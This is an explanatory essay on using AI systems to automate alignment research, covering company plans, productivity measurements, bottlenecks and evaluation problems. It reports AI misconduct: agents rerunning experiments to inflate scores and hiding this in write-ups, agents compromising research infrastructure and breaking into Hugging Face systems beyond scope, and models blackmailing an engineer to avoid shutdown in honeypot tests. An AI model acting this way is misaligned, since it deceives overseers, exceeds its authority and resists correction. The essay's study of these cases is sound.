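# Using automated AI research to speed up AI alignment

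## What does it mean to automate alignment research?

Automated alignment research is the use of AI systems to do research on AI alignment. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people intend, including in situations that did not come up in training. OpenAI and Anthropic, which build some of the most capable language models, both want AI systems to take over a large part of this research, and both already use them for some of it.

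The alignment problem arises because developers make a language model by repeating a simple adjustment to a huge network, using enormous amounts of computing power, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line. They then find out by experiment what they have made. *An Alien Mind*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026), describes alignment as getting the AI to "try to do the right thing" by human standards, and divides it into two parts. Goal alignment concerns whether the model tries to accomplish the goal it is given. Value alignment concerns whether it keeps to general principles, such as honesty, when its instructions conflict or its situation is unlike its training. Pachocki sees generalisation as the fundamental difficulty, because a model may behave well in every situation its developers thought to train on and still act badly in a new one.

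Capability research makes AI systems better at tasks such as mathematics or programming for hours without help, whatever people use those abilities for. Alignment research studies whether a system will use its abilities as intended, how to train it to do so, and how to check that it does. The two fields share most of their tools and some of their results. For example, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they rated highly. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) presents this as the company's main alignment technique, and Pachocki notes that it was also key to training the early AI assistants.

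### One study from question to decision

A hypothetical study of sycophancy, a real concern, shows what work there is to automate. A model is sycophantic when it tells people what they want to hear. Human feedback can teach it to do this, because if raters prefer answers that agree with them, training rewards agreement. OpenAI warned of this in 2022. Suppose a team has an idea for a training method and wants to know whether it makes a model less sycophantic.

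Some of the team's tasks are much easier to check than others. In November 2024, Jan Leike adopted the words "crisp" and "fuzzy" for this difference in his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, defines the terms. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether someone has met them. A fuzzy task, such as judging what a research paper implies, lacks such criteria, so reasonable experts may disagree.

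The team begins by choosing its question. It has to decide whether to study sycophancy or another problem, since the model may also deceive people or cheat on tests. If it chooses sycophancy, it also has to decide which kind to study, such as giving way on facts or praising bad essays. These choices are fuzzy because there is no answer key, so researchers rely on research taste, the ability to choose which problems, experiments and results deserve attention.

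The team then needs a way to measure sycophancy. It collects 1,000 factual questions that the model answers correctly, has a script reply "I don't think that's right" to each answer, and counts how often the model gives way. The counting is crisp, but deciding whether the count can stand for sycophancy is fuzzy. The count is a proxy, something measurable that stands in for the property the team cares about, and it may not match that property. A model that never changed its mind, even when it was wrong, would get a perfect score, and so would a model that held firm on facts but flattered users about their poetry.

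Once the team has a measure, it proposes a method. It will write several thousand conversations in which an assistant politely keeps to a correct answer, and train the model on them. Coming up with a good idea takes taste, but a bad idea is easy to detect because anyone can try it and check the score. Running the experiment is the most clear-cut step, because the code either works or fails and the scores before and after training can be compared. Suppose the model gave way on 40% of the questions before training and on 8% after.

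The team also wants to check whether the result holds in other situations, using a held-out test that it didn't look at while developing the method. It might try conversations in which the user is right and the model is wrong, where the model should yield, or ask the model to comment on a weak business plan. Scoring the conversations is crisp, but scoring the comments is less so. Choosing which of the endless possible situations to test is fuzzy, and so is interpreting a mixed result. If the model now stands by its facts but praises weak business plans as warmly as before, the experts may well disagree about whether the method worked.

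The team's 8% is then combined with other evidence about the same model from earlier studies, probes of the network's internal activity and transcripts of real use. Bowkis and colleagues call the result an overall safety assessment, a combined judgement of how likely a model is to be safe. Their own version is narrower and estimates the probability that the model is not scheming, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Combining evidence is fuzzy because the pieces overlap. Two studies that used the same 1,000 questions share any flaws in those questions, so the second adds less than it seems to, and somebody has to judge how much less. The last step is to decide whether to release the model, train it further or hold it back, which depends on that assessment and on how bad a mistake would be.

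The crisp work is therefore in the middle of the loop, with fuzzy work at both ends. Fuzzy work is sometimes easy to check. Few people could write down a rule for recognising a bus in a photograph, but nearly everyone can tell whether a given answer is right. Checking is unreliable for what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise tasks, which are fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Their example is the luminiferous aether, a medium for light waves that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted without good evidence. They argue that alignment research contains many such tasks, and more fuzzy tasks overall than capability research does. A capability researcher can train a model, test it on a benchmark, adjust and repeat. The corresponding test in alignment would be to deploy a model and see whether it takes a harmful action. Nobody can safely do that with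 a dangerous model, so researchers use proxies instead.

This is a difference of degree. Pachocki reports that OpenAI's researchers also spend a lot of time trying to understand how capabilities generalise, and that current training methods improve easily measured abilities faster than others. Still, a capability researcher who misjudges a proxy will usually find out when customers use the product, while an alignment researcher may find out too late.

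### Empirical, conceptual and direct work

The steps of the loop need different kinds of labour, and AI may take them over at different times. In *Three types of automated alignment work* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, Owen Cotton-Barratt divides the field on this basis.

Empirical alignment research involves designing and running experiments, given some notion of what to aim for. In the invented study, this includes training the model on those several thousand conversations and comparing the two scores. Conceptual alignment research involves working out what to aim for, how to get there and how to measure it. In the same study, this includes defining the difference between sycophancy and a healthy readiness to accept correction. Direct alignment work makes a particular system more aligned, for instance by removing conversations that reward flattery from the next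 model's training data. Cotton-Barratt compares empirical work to science and direct work to engineering. Developers have already automated some direct work. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, for example, a model scores answers for properties such as honesty in place of human raters.

The least obvious part of his scheme is that he counts designing measures as conceptual work. Researchers who design benchmarks usually consider their work empirical, and he grants that the two kinds of work are tightly intertwined in current practice, with the benchmark often the hardest part. He separates them because of how automation is likely to go. An AI system needs largely the same skills to design and run alignment experiments as it does for capability experiments, which companies are automating anyway. An agent with those skills could raise the score on a sycophancy test without being any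 good at judging whether the test measures sycophancy. That judgement resembles theoretical research, where there is no verifiable signal of progress. He therefore thinks a great deal of automated empirical work may arrive before good automated conceptual work, and concludes that people should put more effort into specifying which measures the agents should try to improve, and less into speeding up the automation of experiments.

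People who have built such agents offer some support for this. Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and executing ideas to designing evaluations. They want to give AI the well-specified problems and reserve human time for the vaguer, riskier ones.

People disagree about how much of that vaguer work stands in the way. Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026) argues that researchers can already measure progress in many areas of alignment. One method is automated auditing, in which an AI agent tries to draw bad behaviour out of the model under test and a separate model grades the transcript. Leike calls it very imperfect but the best alignment metric available. Where no metric exists, he suggests, researchers could write a scoring guide, let agents optimise against it, and refine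 it until it is hard to cheat. That may well work for sycophancy, where a person can read the transcripts and see how the agents cheated. It is less promising for models whose actions people no longer understand, a case Leike himself describes as unsolved.

### The aim since 2022

Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed "a minimal viable product for alignment" in March 2022. The phrase comes from the software business, where it means the simplest version of a product that is already useful. Leike used it to mean an AI system just aligned and capable enough to speed up alignment research. That system could then help align its more capable successors, so people would not have to solve the whole problem themselves.

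OpenAI adopted the idea that August as one of three pillars of its alignment work. The models of the time could not yet do alignment research, but OpenAI expected its researchers to spend less and less time producing it and more and more time reviewing what AI systems had produced. It reasoned that evaluating such research is substantially easier than producing it, an assumption that fuzzy tasks challenge. The company also admitted that the least capable model able to help might already be too dangerous if it were not properly aligned, in which case the plan would offer little.

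In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced the goal of building "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". The company would run it on vast amounts of computing power and use it to align superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, were to lead the work, with four years to solve the core technical problems and 20% of the computing power that OpenAI had secured by then. In a podcast interview that month, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike described automation as handing over research task by task rather than replacing researchers one at a time.

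The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike both left OpenAI in May 2024. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reports that Leike said as he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the company had invested too little computing power in the problem. OpenAI replied that the work would continue in its other research teams, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded there was a lot more to do. Fortune (2024) reported that the company had never fulfilled the 20% commitment. Leike joined Anthropic that same month, where, according to Fortune (2024), automated alignment research would be part of the new team's work.

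By 2026 both companies were pursuing the aim again. Anthropic's *Alignment is not solved* restates it as building a model that is as good as the company's own researchers at alignment research, and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. At OpenAI, Pachocki lists building an automated AI researcher and "iterating with it on the alignment problem" under the first of the company's three priorities. OpenAI's emphasis has shifted since 2023, when it promised an automated alignment researcher. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) promises a researcher for both deep learning and alignment. The paper argues that an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher", though that depends on the company assigning it such work.

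### Tool, collaborator, independent researcher

"Automated" covers very different arrangements, and they differ mainly in who does the fuzzy steps.

An AI system used as a tool carries out a step that a person has specified. For example, a researcher asks for a training script and decides what to do with the result. This degree of automation is already routine. According to *Alignment is not solved*, by January 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was writing almost all of the research code, running standard procedures mostly by itself, and doing most of the transcript reading.

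A collaborator is given a problem and a measure of success, and works through several steps alone, including proposing methods, while people choose the target and evaluate the results. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), copies of Claude worked this way on one open problem, which the researchers had picked because it had a single objective measure of success. OpenAI's "research intern" falls somewhere between a tool and a collaborator. It is a system that can take on clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would occupy a skilled researcher for several days. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached this goal, but people still provide much of the direction. According to the company's own figures for the preceding six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours, and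 very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

An independent AI researcher would also choose the questions, invent the measures and put together much of the safety assessment. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. OpenAI describes a researcher working under human supervision. What that supervision could involve at that point is an open question. Bowkis and colleagues compare the human role to that of a funding body judging the results of a grant.

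People have used the term "automated alignment researcher" for more than one of these degrees. OpenAI used it in 2023 for something roughly human-level, while Anthropic used it in 2026 for copies of Claude with a few extra tools and a problem to work on. The broader use, for any AI agent that carries out research steps by itself on an alignment problem, is more practical because it doesn't specify how good the agent is.

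Even when people stay in charge of the fuzzy steps, they don't make all the fuzzy choices. Bowkis and colleagues point out that apparently crisp tasks are full of small judgement calls. An agent that searches for a model's bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test situation, how to interpret what happens and what to report. In the sycophancy study, an agent that only wrote the test script would still decide how firmly the simulated user objects. The model may give way much less often to a mild objection than to an angry one, and a researcher who reads "8%" may never learn that the agent made this choice.

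## Will AI that does AI research set the pace of progress?

Alignment researchers have to keep up with the systems they study, so the faster those systems improve, the more urgently researchers need automation. Research agents affect that speed because AI companies also use them to make the next model more capable.

The argument that AI will set the pace is that each improvement in AI speeds up the research that leads to the next one. Progress in AI comes from research labour, which means thinking up, building and testing improvements, and from the computing power needed to run the tests and train the models. AI systems can supply some of the labour. Better systems can supply more of it, because they can take on harder tasks and because a company can run as many copies as its chips allow. The pace therefore comes to depend less on how many researchers a company can hire and more on how good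 its AI is. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own more capable successors.

Most people agree that progress needs both labour and computing power. They disagree about how much of the labour AI can supply, and about how much extra labour helps while computing power and human attention stay scarce.

### What the companies have measured

Most of the evidence that AI can supply research labour comes from AI companies, which have an interest in the answer but also have nearly all the data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company's staff merged into its codebase in May. Before Anthropic released its coding agent in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The typical engineer now merges eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic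 warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure only quantity.

In March 2026 Anthropic also asked 130 of its research staff how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, then its best model, compared with what they would produce without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The company believes the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

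Anthropic gets a cleaner comparison from a test it repeats with every new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. This is a single task with an easily measured result, and the size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so the test doesn't show that Anthropic trains its models 52 times faster than before.

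OpenAI has mostly counted how much its agents work. By mid-August 2026, when the company was about to declare its "research intern" goal met, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of running time as a workday. Before June, according to OpenAI, the agents' total had been below the humans'. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the October figures from a second report, released in November. Agent use had reached 5.7 agent-workdays a day per researcher, and the median researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day, up from about $600 in August. These numbers measure activity, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end still adds a full workday to the count.

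The November report also estimates how often agents finished a delegated task without anyone stepping in. The rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The mix of tasks changed over those months, so researchers may just have learned what to delegate. Success also varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed about 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of a finished model.

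The closest thing to a measurement of the pace comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In an early November assessment of Anthropic, summarised by The Rundown AI, METR found that the company's models were improving on benchmarks of clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration, but it had no controlled experiment to rely on, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

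Readers on the forum LessWrong have questioned this estimate. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that the data fit quite well with a sudden jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by a trend about 1.63 times as steep as the old one. In *Grendel1209's Shortform*, Grendel1209 (2026) argues that if AI assistance had nearly doubled Anthropic's pace, a similar speedup should be visible at OpenAI, whose models are not far behind, and doubts that OpenAI's November figures fit. Neither is a rigorous analysis, but both are fair reminders of how few data points there are. An acceleration of 1.5 to 2 times seems plausible, at least for progress on tasks with a clear score.

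### Whole projects, without the answer

Carrying out a research project takes much more than finishing a delegated task. In 2026, two groups outside the companies tested whether agents could carry out research projects, and the agents did badly in both tests.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), from Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, reports a test of whether AI can invent a training method as good as one that people had recently invented. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the paper that introduced SDPO, were each asked to develop a new method that would beat a strong existing baseline. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

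On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores at similar training times and excluded gains that came from breaking the task's rules, the figure fell to 15%. Even that seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Their write-ups gave a different impression. Both models had repeated almost identical training runs so that chance variation would eventually produce a better score, and their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of the agents' research carefully, which would use up some of the time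 the agents were supposed to save.

They then tried newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by rebuilding part of SDPO without acknowledging it, and Fable 5.1 started to rebuild it but gave up after several failed experiments. Both still fell short of the original. The agents therefore struggled to make a known idea work, as well as to come up with it themselves.

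The other test gave the agents no score to optimize. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished research papers, gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, and had researchers who had written those papers review the results. In this method, which they call a shadow evaluation, the agent cannot look up the answer because the paper is not yet public, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question. One question, from a team that included researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models take on and how far people can control them, which is close to alignment research. The other asked for a way to detect when a model that works on tables of data is given data different from the kind it was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for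 running the model, and a separate budget for experiments.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed twelve collaborators beforehand, and nine of the eleven who answered the relevant question had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The researchers who wrote the original papers still rejected both results, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

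The agents' failures were mostly failures of judgement. They began with hypotheses much like the human authors' own, then abandoned them after quick tests on small datasets, some of which they had made up. One agent had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both finished with more than half of their credit unspent. The AI reviewers available to them found many of the faults that the human experts later found. Over fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of designing a better study.

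Two papers are a very small sample, and the human reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were reading and may have preferred their own approach. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software around it, they saw nearly all the same failures. A more serious reason for caution is that Anthropic has replaced Opus 4.8 several times. Owen and Bye themselves call recent progress exceptionally fast and say that current models score far better than those of a year ago, so the studies are good evidence about mid-2026 but weaker evidence about 2027.

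### The bottleneck formula

Amdahl's law, a simple formula from computing, gives the overall effect on research if AI does some parts very quickly and other parts hardly at all. Anthropic applies the same reasoning to its own organisation.

Let p be the share of the work that AI takes over, measured by the time it used to take, and let s be how many times faster AI does it. If a project used to take one unit of time, the part that AI has not taken over still takes 1 − p. The automated part now takes p/s. The overall speedup is the old time divided by the new time:

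overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI takes over 80% of the work on a project and does it ten times faster, the automated work takes 8% of the project's original time and the remaining human work takes 20%. The project then takes 28% of its original time, a speedup of about 3.6. The human work still takes 20% however fast the AI becomes, so the speedup can never exceed 5.

Making the AI ten times faster again, so that s is 100, raises the speedup only from 3.6 to 4.8. Raising p from 0.8 to 0.9 while s stays at 10 increases the speedup to 5.3 and lifts the ceiling from 5 to 10. This qualifies the claim that better AI will keep accelerating research. Once AI is fast, further acceleration comes mainly from AI learning to do the work that people still have to do.

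The p in the formula is a share of working time, so Anthropic's 80% of merged code can't be used for it, because that is a share of lines. If coding used to take up 40% of a researcher's time, and Claude now does 80% of the coding ten times faster, then p is 0.32 and the overall speedup is 1.4. By the same reasoning, a true fourfold speedup would require AI to have taken over at least three quarters of what used to fill the researchers' time.

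A newer Anthropic index provides a more suitable figure for p, since it weights research and development tasks by human working time. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. To "lead" means to complete most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the index relies partly on Claude's own ratings. If Claude did that 26% instantly and nothing else changed, research would go 1.35 times as fast. METR's figure of 1.9 would require p to be at least 0.47. The two figures can still be consistent, since Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, and better benchmark scores can come from more computing power as well as from faster research. But the comparison gives some reason to doubt the higher estimates of how much AI has sped up research so far.

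The formula assumes a fixed project whose steps follow one another, but real laboratories are more flexible. A researcher can plan one study while agents run four others. People also find new work for the agents. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes to a class of software errors at Anthropic, which the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. Without AI, nobody would have spent that long on them. Such work increases a company's output without shortening its existing projects.

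Anthropic draws an optimistic conclusion from the same reasoning. If setting the direction is only a single-digit percentage of research work, then even an AI that never learns to do it could take over almost everything else. If people still do 5% of the work, research can speed up by at most a factor of 20. The share left to people may be larger, though, because it includes at least two things besides setting the direction.

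### Waiting for chips, waiting for people

An agent can write the code for an experiment in minutes, but if the experiment needs three days of training on a given set of chips, the training still takes three days. If people used to spend two days preparing the experiment and one day analysing it, making both instant would cut the total from six days to three, and more labour couldn't cut it further. Running more experiments in parallel would require more chips, and the agents compete with the experiments for chips because they run on them too.

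Researchers can partly make up for scarce computing power by designing smaller experiments or choosing better ones. How fast a fully automated laboratory would be depends largely on how far they can do this. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, ask how much faster AI progress would be with a million AIs, each better than the best human researcher. Progress might be enormously faster if cleverness can replace computing power, but otherwise most of the AIs would be waiting for computing power to run their experiments. Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate relies on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments would do the most to settle it.

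OpenAI's figures can be read either way. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but the company's computing power had also grown a lot, and OpenAI expects computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. In the November data, Grendel1209 noticed that agent use and lines of code had risen sharply while the number of experiments per researcher had nearly levelled out. A shortage of chips would produce this pattern, but so would a shift to larger experiments or a lot of code that wasn't much needed.

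Automated research also has to wait for people. As Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, human review became a new bottleneck, and the company has since given part of the reviewing to Claude as well. Anthropic's staff also now produce far more ideas and prototypes than the company can pursue. OpenAI had the same difficulty in mathematics in October 2026, when it released a large batch of results from an internal model. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, and revised fourteen others at the same time.

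People have to monitor the agents that do research as well as check their results. OpenAI's chief scientist expects AI progress "to increasingly be bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring" (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In August it put further security restrictions on its Astra model, and within a week the computing power going to Astra-class models in the training workloads it analysed fell by another 59%. Increased use of other models made up for about 85% of that drop. So a safety measure can slow work on one model considerably while the laboratory as a whole continues at close to its usual rate.

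### Can AI learn research taste?

Research taste matters more as the other parts of research get easier. When experiments are easy to set up but chips are scarce, a researcher who can pick the right three of a hundred possible experiments has a large advantage. For now that researcher is usually human, and OpenAI's agents still do very little high-level planning. Researchers OpenAI interviewed for its November report complained of the agents' poor judgement and "AI slop".

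Anthropic has two replies to the objection that a lack of research taste will hold back progress. The first is that progress seldom depends on brilliant ideas. Inventions such as the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, come years apart. In between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is good at that. If this is right, the failures that Kirgis and colleagues observed may not slow progress much, because the agents failed at a kind of research that the companies rarely need. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research and how much on improving well-specified measures. Nobody outside the companies seems to know, and much of the disagreement about pace stems from this uncertainty. But even incremental work requires noticing which problems matter, and the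 agents in the shadow evaluations were poor at abandoning an approach that wasn't working.

The second reply is that taste may be an ability like any other, which models lack for a while and then acquire, as they did with explaining jokes. Anthropic's main evidence is a study of research sessions from January to March 2026, in which its staff worked with Claude on open-ended problems such as a training run that kept crashing. It picked out 129 moments when the researcher had chosen a direction that sent the session off course before it recovered. It showed various models only the work up to that point and asked each what it would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the human had suggested the better step. It preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Opus 4.5, the best model of November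 2025.

Anthropic tested the models on 129 moments when the human was known to have chosen poorly, so the 64% doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than the company's researchers. As a check, the company ran the same test on 127 moments when the human's next step had been strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Taking both figures at face value, the judge would prefer a model's suggestions more than half the time only if more than two thirds of a researcher's choices were poor. The rise from 51% to 64% in five months is more informative, because the models were tested on the same 129 cases. It shows that they got better at choosing the next step of an investigation, where the result is usually known within hours. Choosing which investigation to begin is harder to learn, because it can take months to find out whether the choice was good.

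The AI reviewers in the shadow evaluations might offer a way to train taste. They spotted faults that the agents had been unable to avoid, and if AI can recognise good research more reliably than it can produce it, developers could reward agents for work that the reviewers approve of. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility but note that both papers were bad, so the reviewers may have been discerning, or they may reject everything.

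People interviewed at OpenAI are unsure how long humans will remain better than AI at coming up with research ideas. They credited humans with the ideas they were asked about behind GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said the company's coding agent helped produce key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. One researcher expressed "no confidence" that humans would keep their advantage, The Rundown AI reports.

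### Three scenarios

Anthropic describes three ways this could go, which correspond roughly to three values of p. In the first, the trend stalls and p stops rising. This might happen because more data and computing power can't provide judgement, or because chips and electricity run short. Anthropic thinks this unlikely, because every capability it can measure has kept improving. For instance, the length of software task that models can complete half the time has recently been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months before. This argument is reasonable for abilities that can be measured, but if progress stalls, it may well stall first in the abilities that are hardest to measure. METR is running into this problem. According to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the capabilities that matter for AI research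 are also becoming harder to measure.

In the second scenario, p rises towards 1 without reaching it. AI does most of the work, while people set directions and judge results, each overseeing a growing share of the work. Anthropic believes we are heading towards this scenario, and the evidence from 2026 fits it best. AI already affects the pace of AI research, probably by a good deal, but chips and human judgement still limit that pace.

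In the third scenario, AI systems take over the remaining human work and build their own successors. The pace of progress would then depend almost entirely on computing power, and people would oversee and verify what an AI-run laboratory produces. Anthropic says the effect on alignment is among the things it is least certain about. The models might be aligned enough, and have enough research taste, to find solutions that people have missed. Or the occasional misbehaviour of today's models might carry over into the successors they build, becoming more frequent and less well understood with each generation until people lose control of the models.

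## Why might alignment research need AI collaborators?

The usual argument for using AI in alignment research is that there is more work than the available researchers can do, and less time to do it as models improve faster. Some people add that the field lacks a theory that human researchers may not find soon by themselves. Whether either reason is good depends on what makes alignment hard to research.

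### No safe way to find out

Alignment researchers want to know how a model would act in situations nobody has tried, including some where it could do serious harm, but they can't observe this directly. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging". Researchers rely instead on benchmarks for common failures, which cover only the failures somebody thought to test for.

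A model can pass every safety test and still fail often in use. Suppose a team tests a model in 10,000 situations that tempt it to misbehave, and it behaves well in all of them. By a standard statistical rule, the team can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. If the model meets a million such situations a day, it could still fail up to about 300 times a day. Even this limit holds only if the tests are a fair sample of what the model will meet in use and the model behaves the same way in both. A model that recognises a test may behave better during the test than afterwards.

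Nobody can safely test a dangerous model by releasing it, so researchers study weaker models and hope that the conclusions carry over to stronger ones, which they may not. When Wen and colleagues had AI agents search for training methods on small models, approaches based on reinforcement learning mostly failed, but the team thinks they might work on more capable models. Rejecting a good method wastes an opportunity, but approving one that works on a weak model and then fails on a strong one is worse. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic lists among the limits of its own safety case the possibility that a model's abilities and inclinations might change suddenly with scale.

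This is why the good behaviour of today's models doesn't reassure some alignment researchers. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Anthropic's Evan Hubinger calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" but says he remains very worried about future ones.

### A test score that misled

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) illustrates these difficulties by describing how Anthropic tried to fix one failure. In 2025 the company had tested models from several developers as agents in fictional workplaces. In one story, a model learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Some models tried to blackmail him. Researchers call such a test a honeypot because it gives the model a tempting chance to misbehave. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time across three honeypots, which involved blackmail, sabotaging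 research and framing someone for a crime.

The team first had Claude write tens of thousands of dilemmas very similar to the test, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation, and trained Sonnet 4 on them. The rate fell only to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the transcripts also included the assistant's reasoning about its ethics, and to about 1% with roughly three times as much of this data.

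Training on honeypot-like cases made the problem look nearly solved on the honeypots, but it did not reduce misalignment in Anthropic's broader automated audit, which the team had not trained against. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on cases like these, showed much the same pattern. It almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without making it much rarer.

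Training data that looked less like the test worked better. In a set the team called "difficult advice", the user, not the assistant, could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight. The assistant gives thoughtful advice in line with Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should act and why. Training on three million tokens (words or parts of words) of this data produced honeypot results as good as training on 85 million tokens of honeypot-like data. Of the models the team compared, the resulting model also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on the audit. In another experiment, the team trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although nobody had written the stories with blackmail in mind.

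It is encouraging that alignment training can carry over to very different situations, but the team can't fully explain why it does. They suspect that the advice data teaches ethical reasoning as well as correct answers. They don't know whether the stories need to portray a psychologically healthy AI, as theirs did, or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would work. Most of the experiments used Anthropic's small and mid-sized models, and the team has no systematic evidence about how the methods scale.

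The honeypot score also became a weaker test as the work went on. A team that compares many datasets by the same score partly chooses its method to suit that score, even if the training data contains no honeypots. The audit result is therefore better evidence that difficult advice works.

### No theory of how training generalises

Seven months after that study, another Anthropic researcher was less hopeful. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible because some training generalizes and some doesn't. For now, researchers mostly find out which does by trying it.

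Pachocki, at OpenAI, divides current methods into two classes and sees a weakness in each. The first is rewarding good behaviour during reinforcement learning, which works well in the situations that training covers but may fail in others. His example is a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents followed a rule against manipulating people but ignored other principles. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) reports that one agent noted that the attack was "outside intended scope" but continued anyway, partly because its peers were doing it. The agent had recognised the limit, so knowing its instructions better would not have stopped it.

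The other class of methods is meant to draw on the good behaviour a model has already absorbed from human writing. Pachocki worries that if developers train a broadly well-meaning model hard enough to solve difficult problems, it may learn to find excuses for whatever solves them.

Anthropic's documents and stories belong to this second class. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits survived reinforcement learning, but they tested this on training tasks aimed at harmlessness, which were themselves likely to improve behaviour. We learn little from this about what happens when tasks reward results regardless of how the model gets them, and the team doesn't claim that its methods would stop a model from learning to cheat where training encourages cheating.

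Without a theory, a company that wants to show its models are safe has to assemble many pieces of indirect evidence. Anthropic's risk report is a detailed example. One of its central claims is that a model is "very unlikely" to be severely misaligned throughout its behaviour without the company knowing. Anthropic supports this with four arguments, based on its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the way it trained the current models, and its alignment tests. Two of these support only "somewhat unlikely", and the other two support "unlikely". Several modest arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent, but these probably overlap, because much of what Anthropic knows about its earlier models comes from similar tests.

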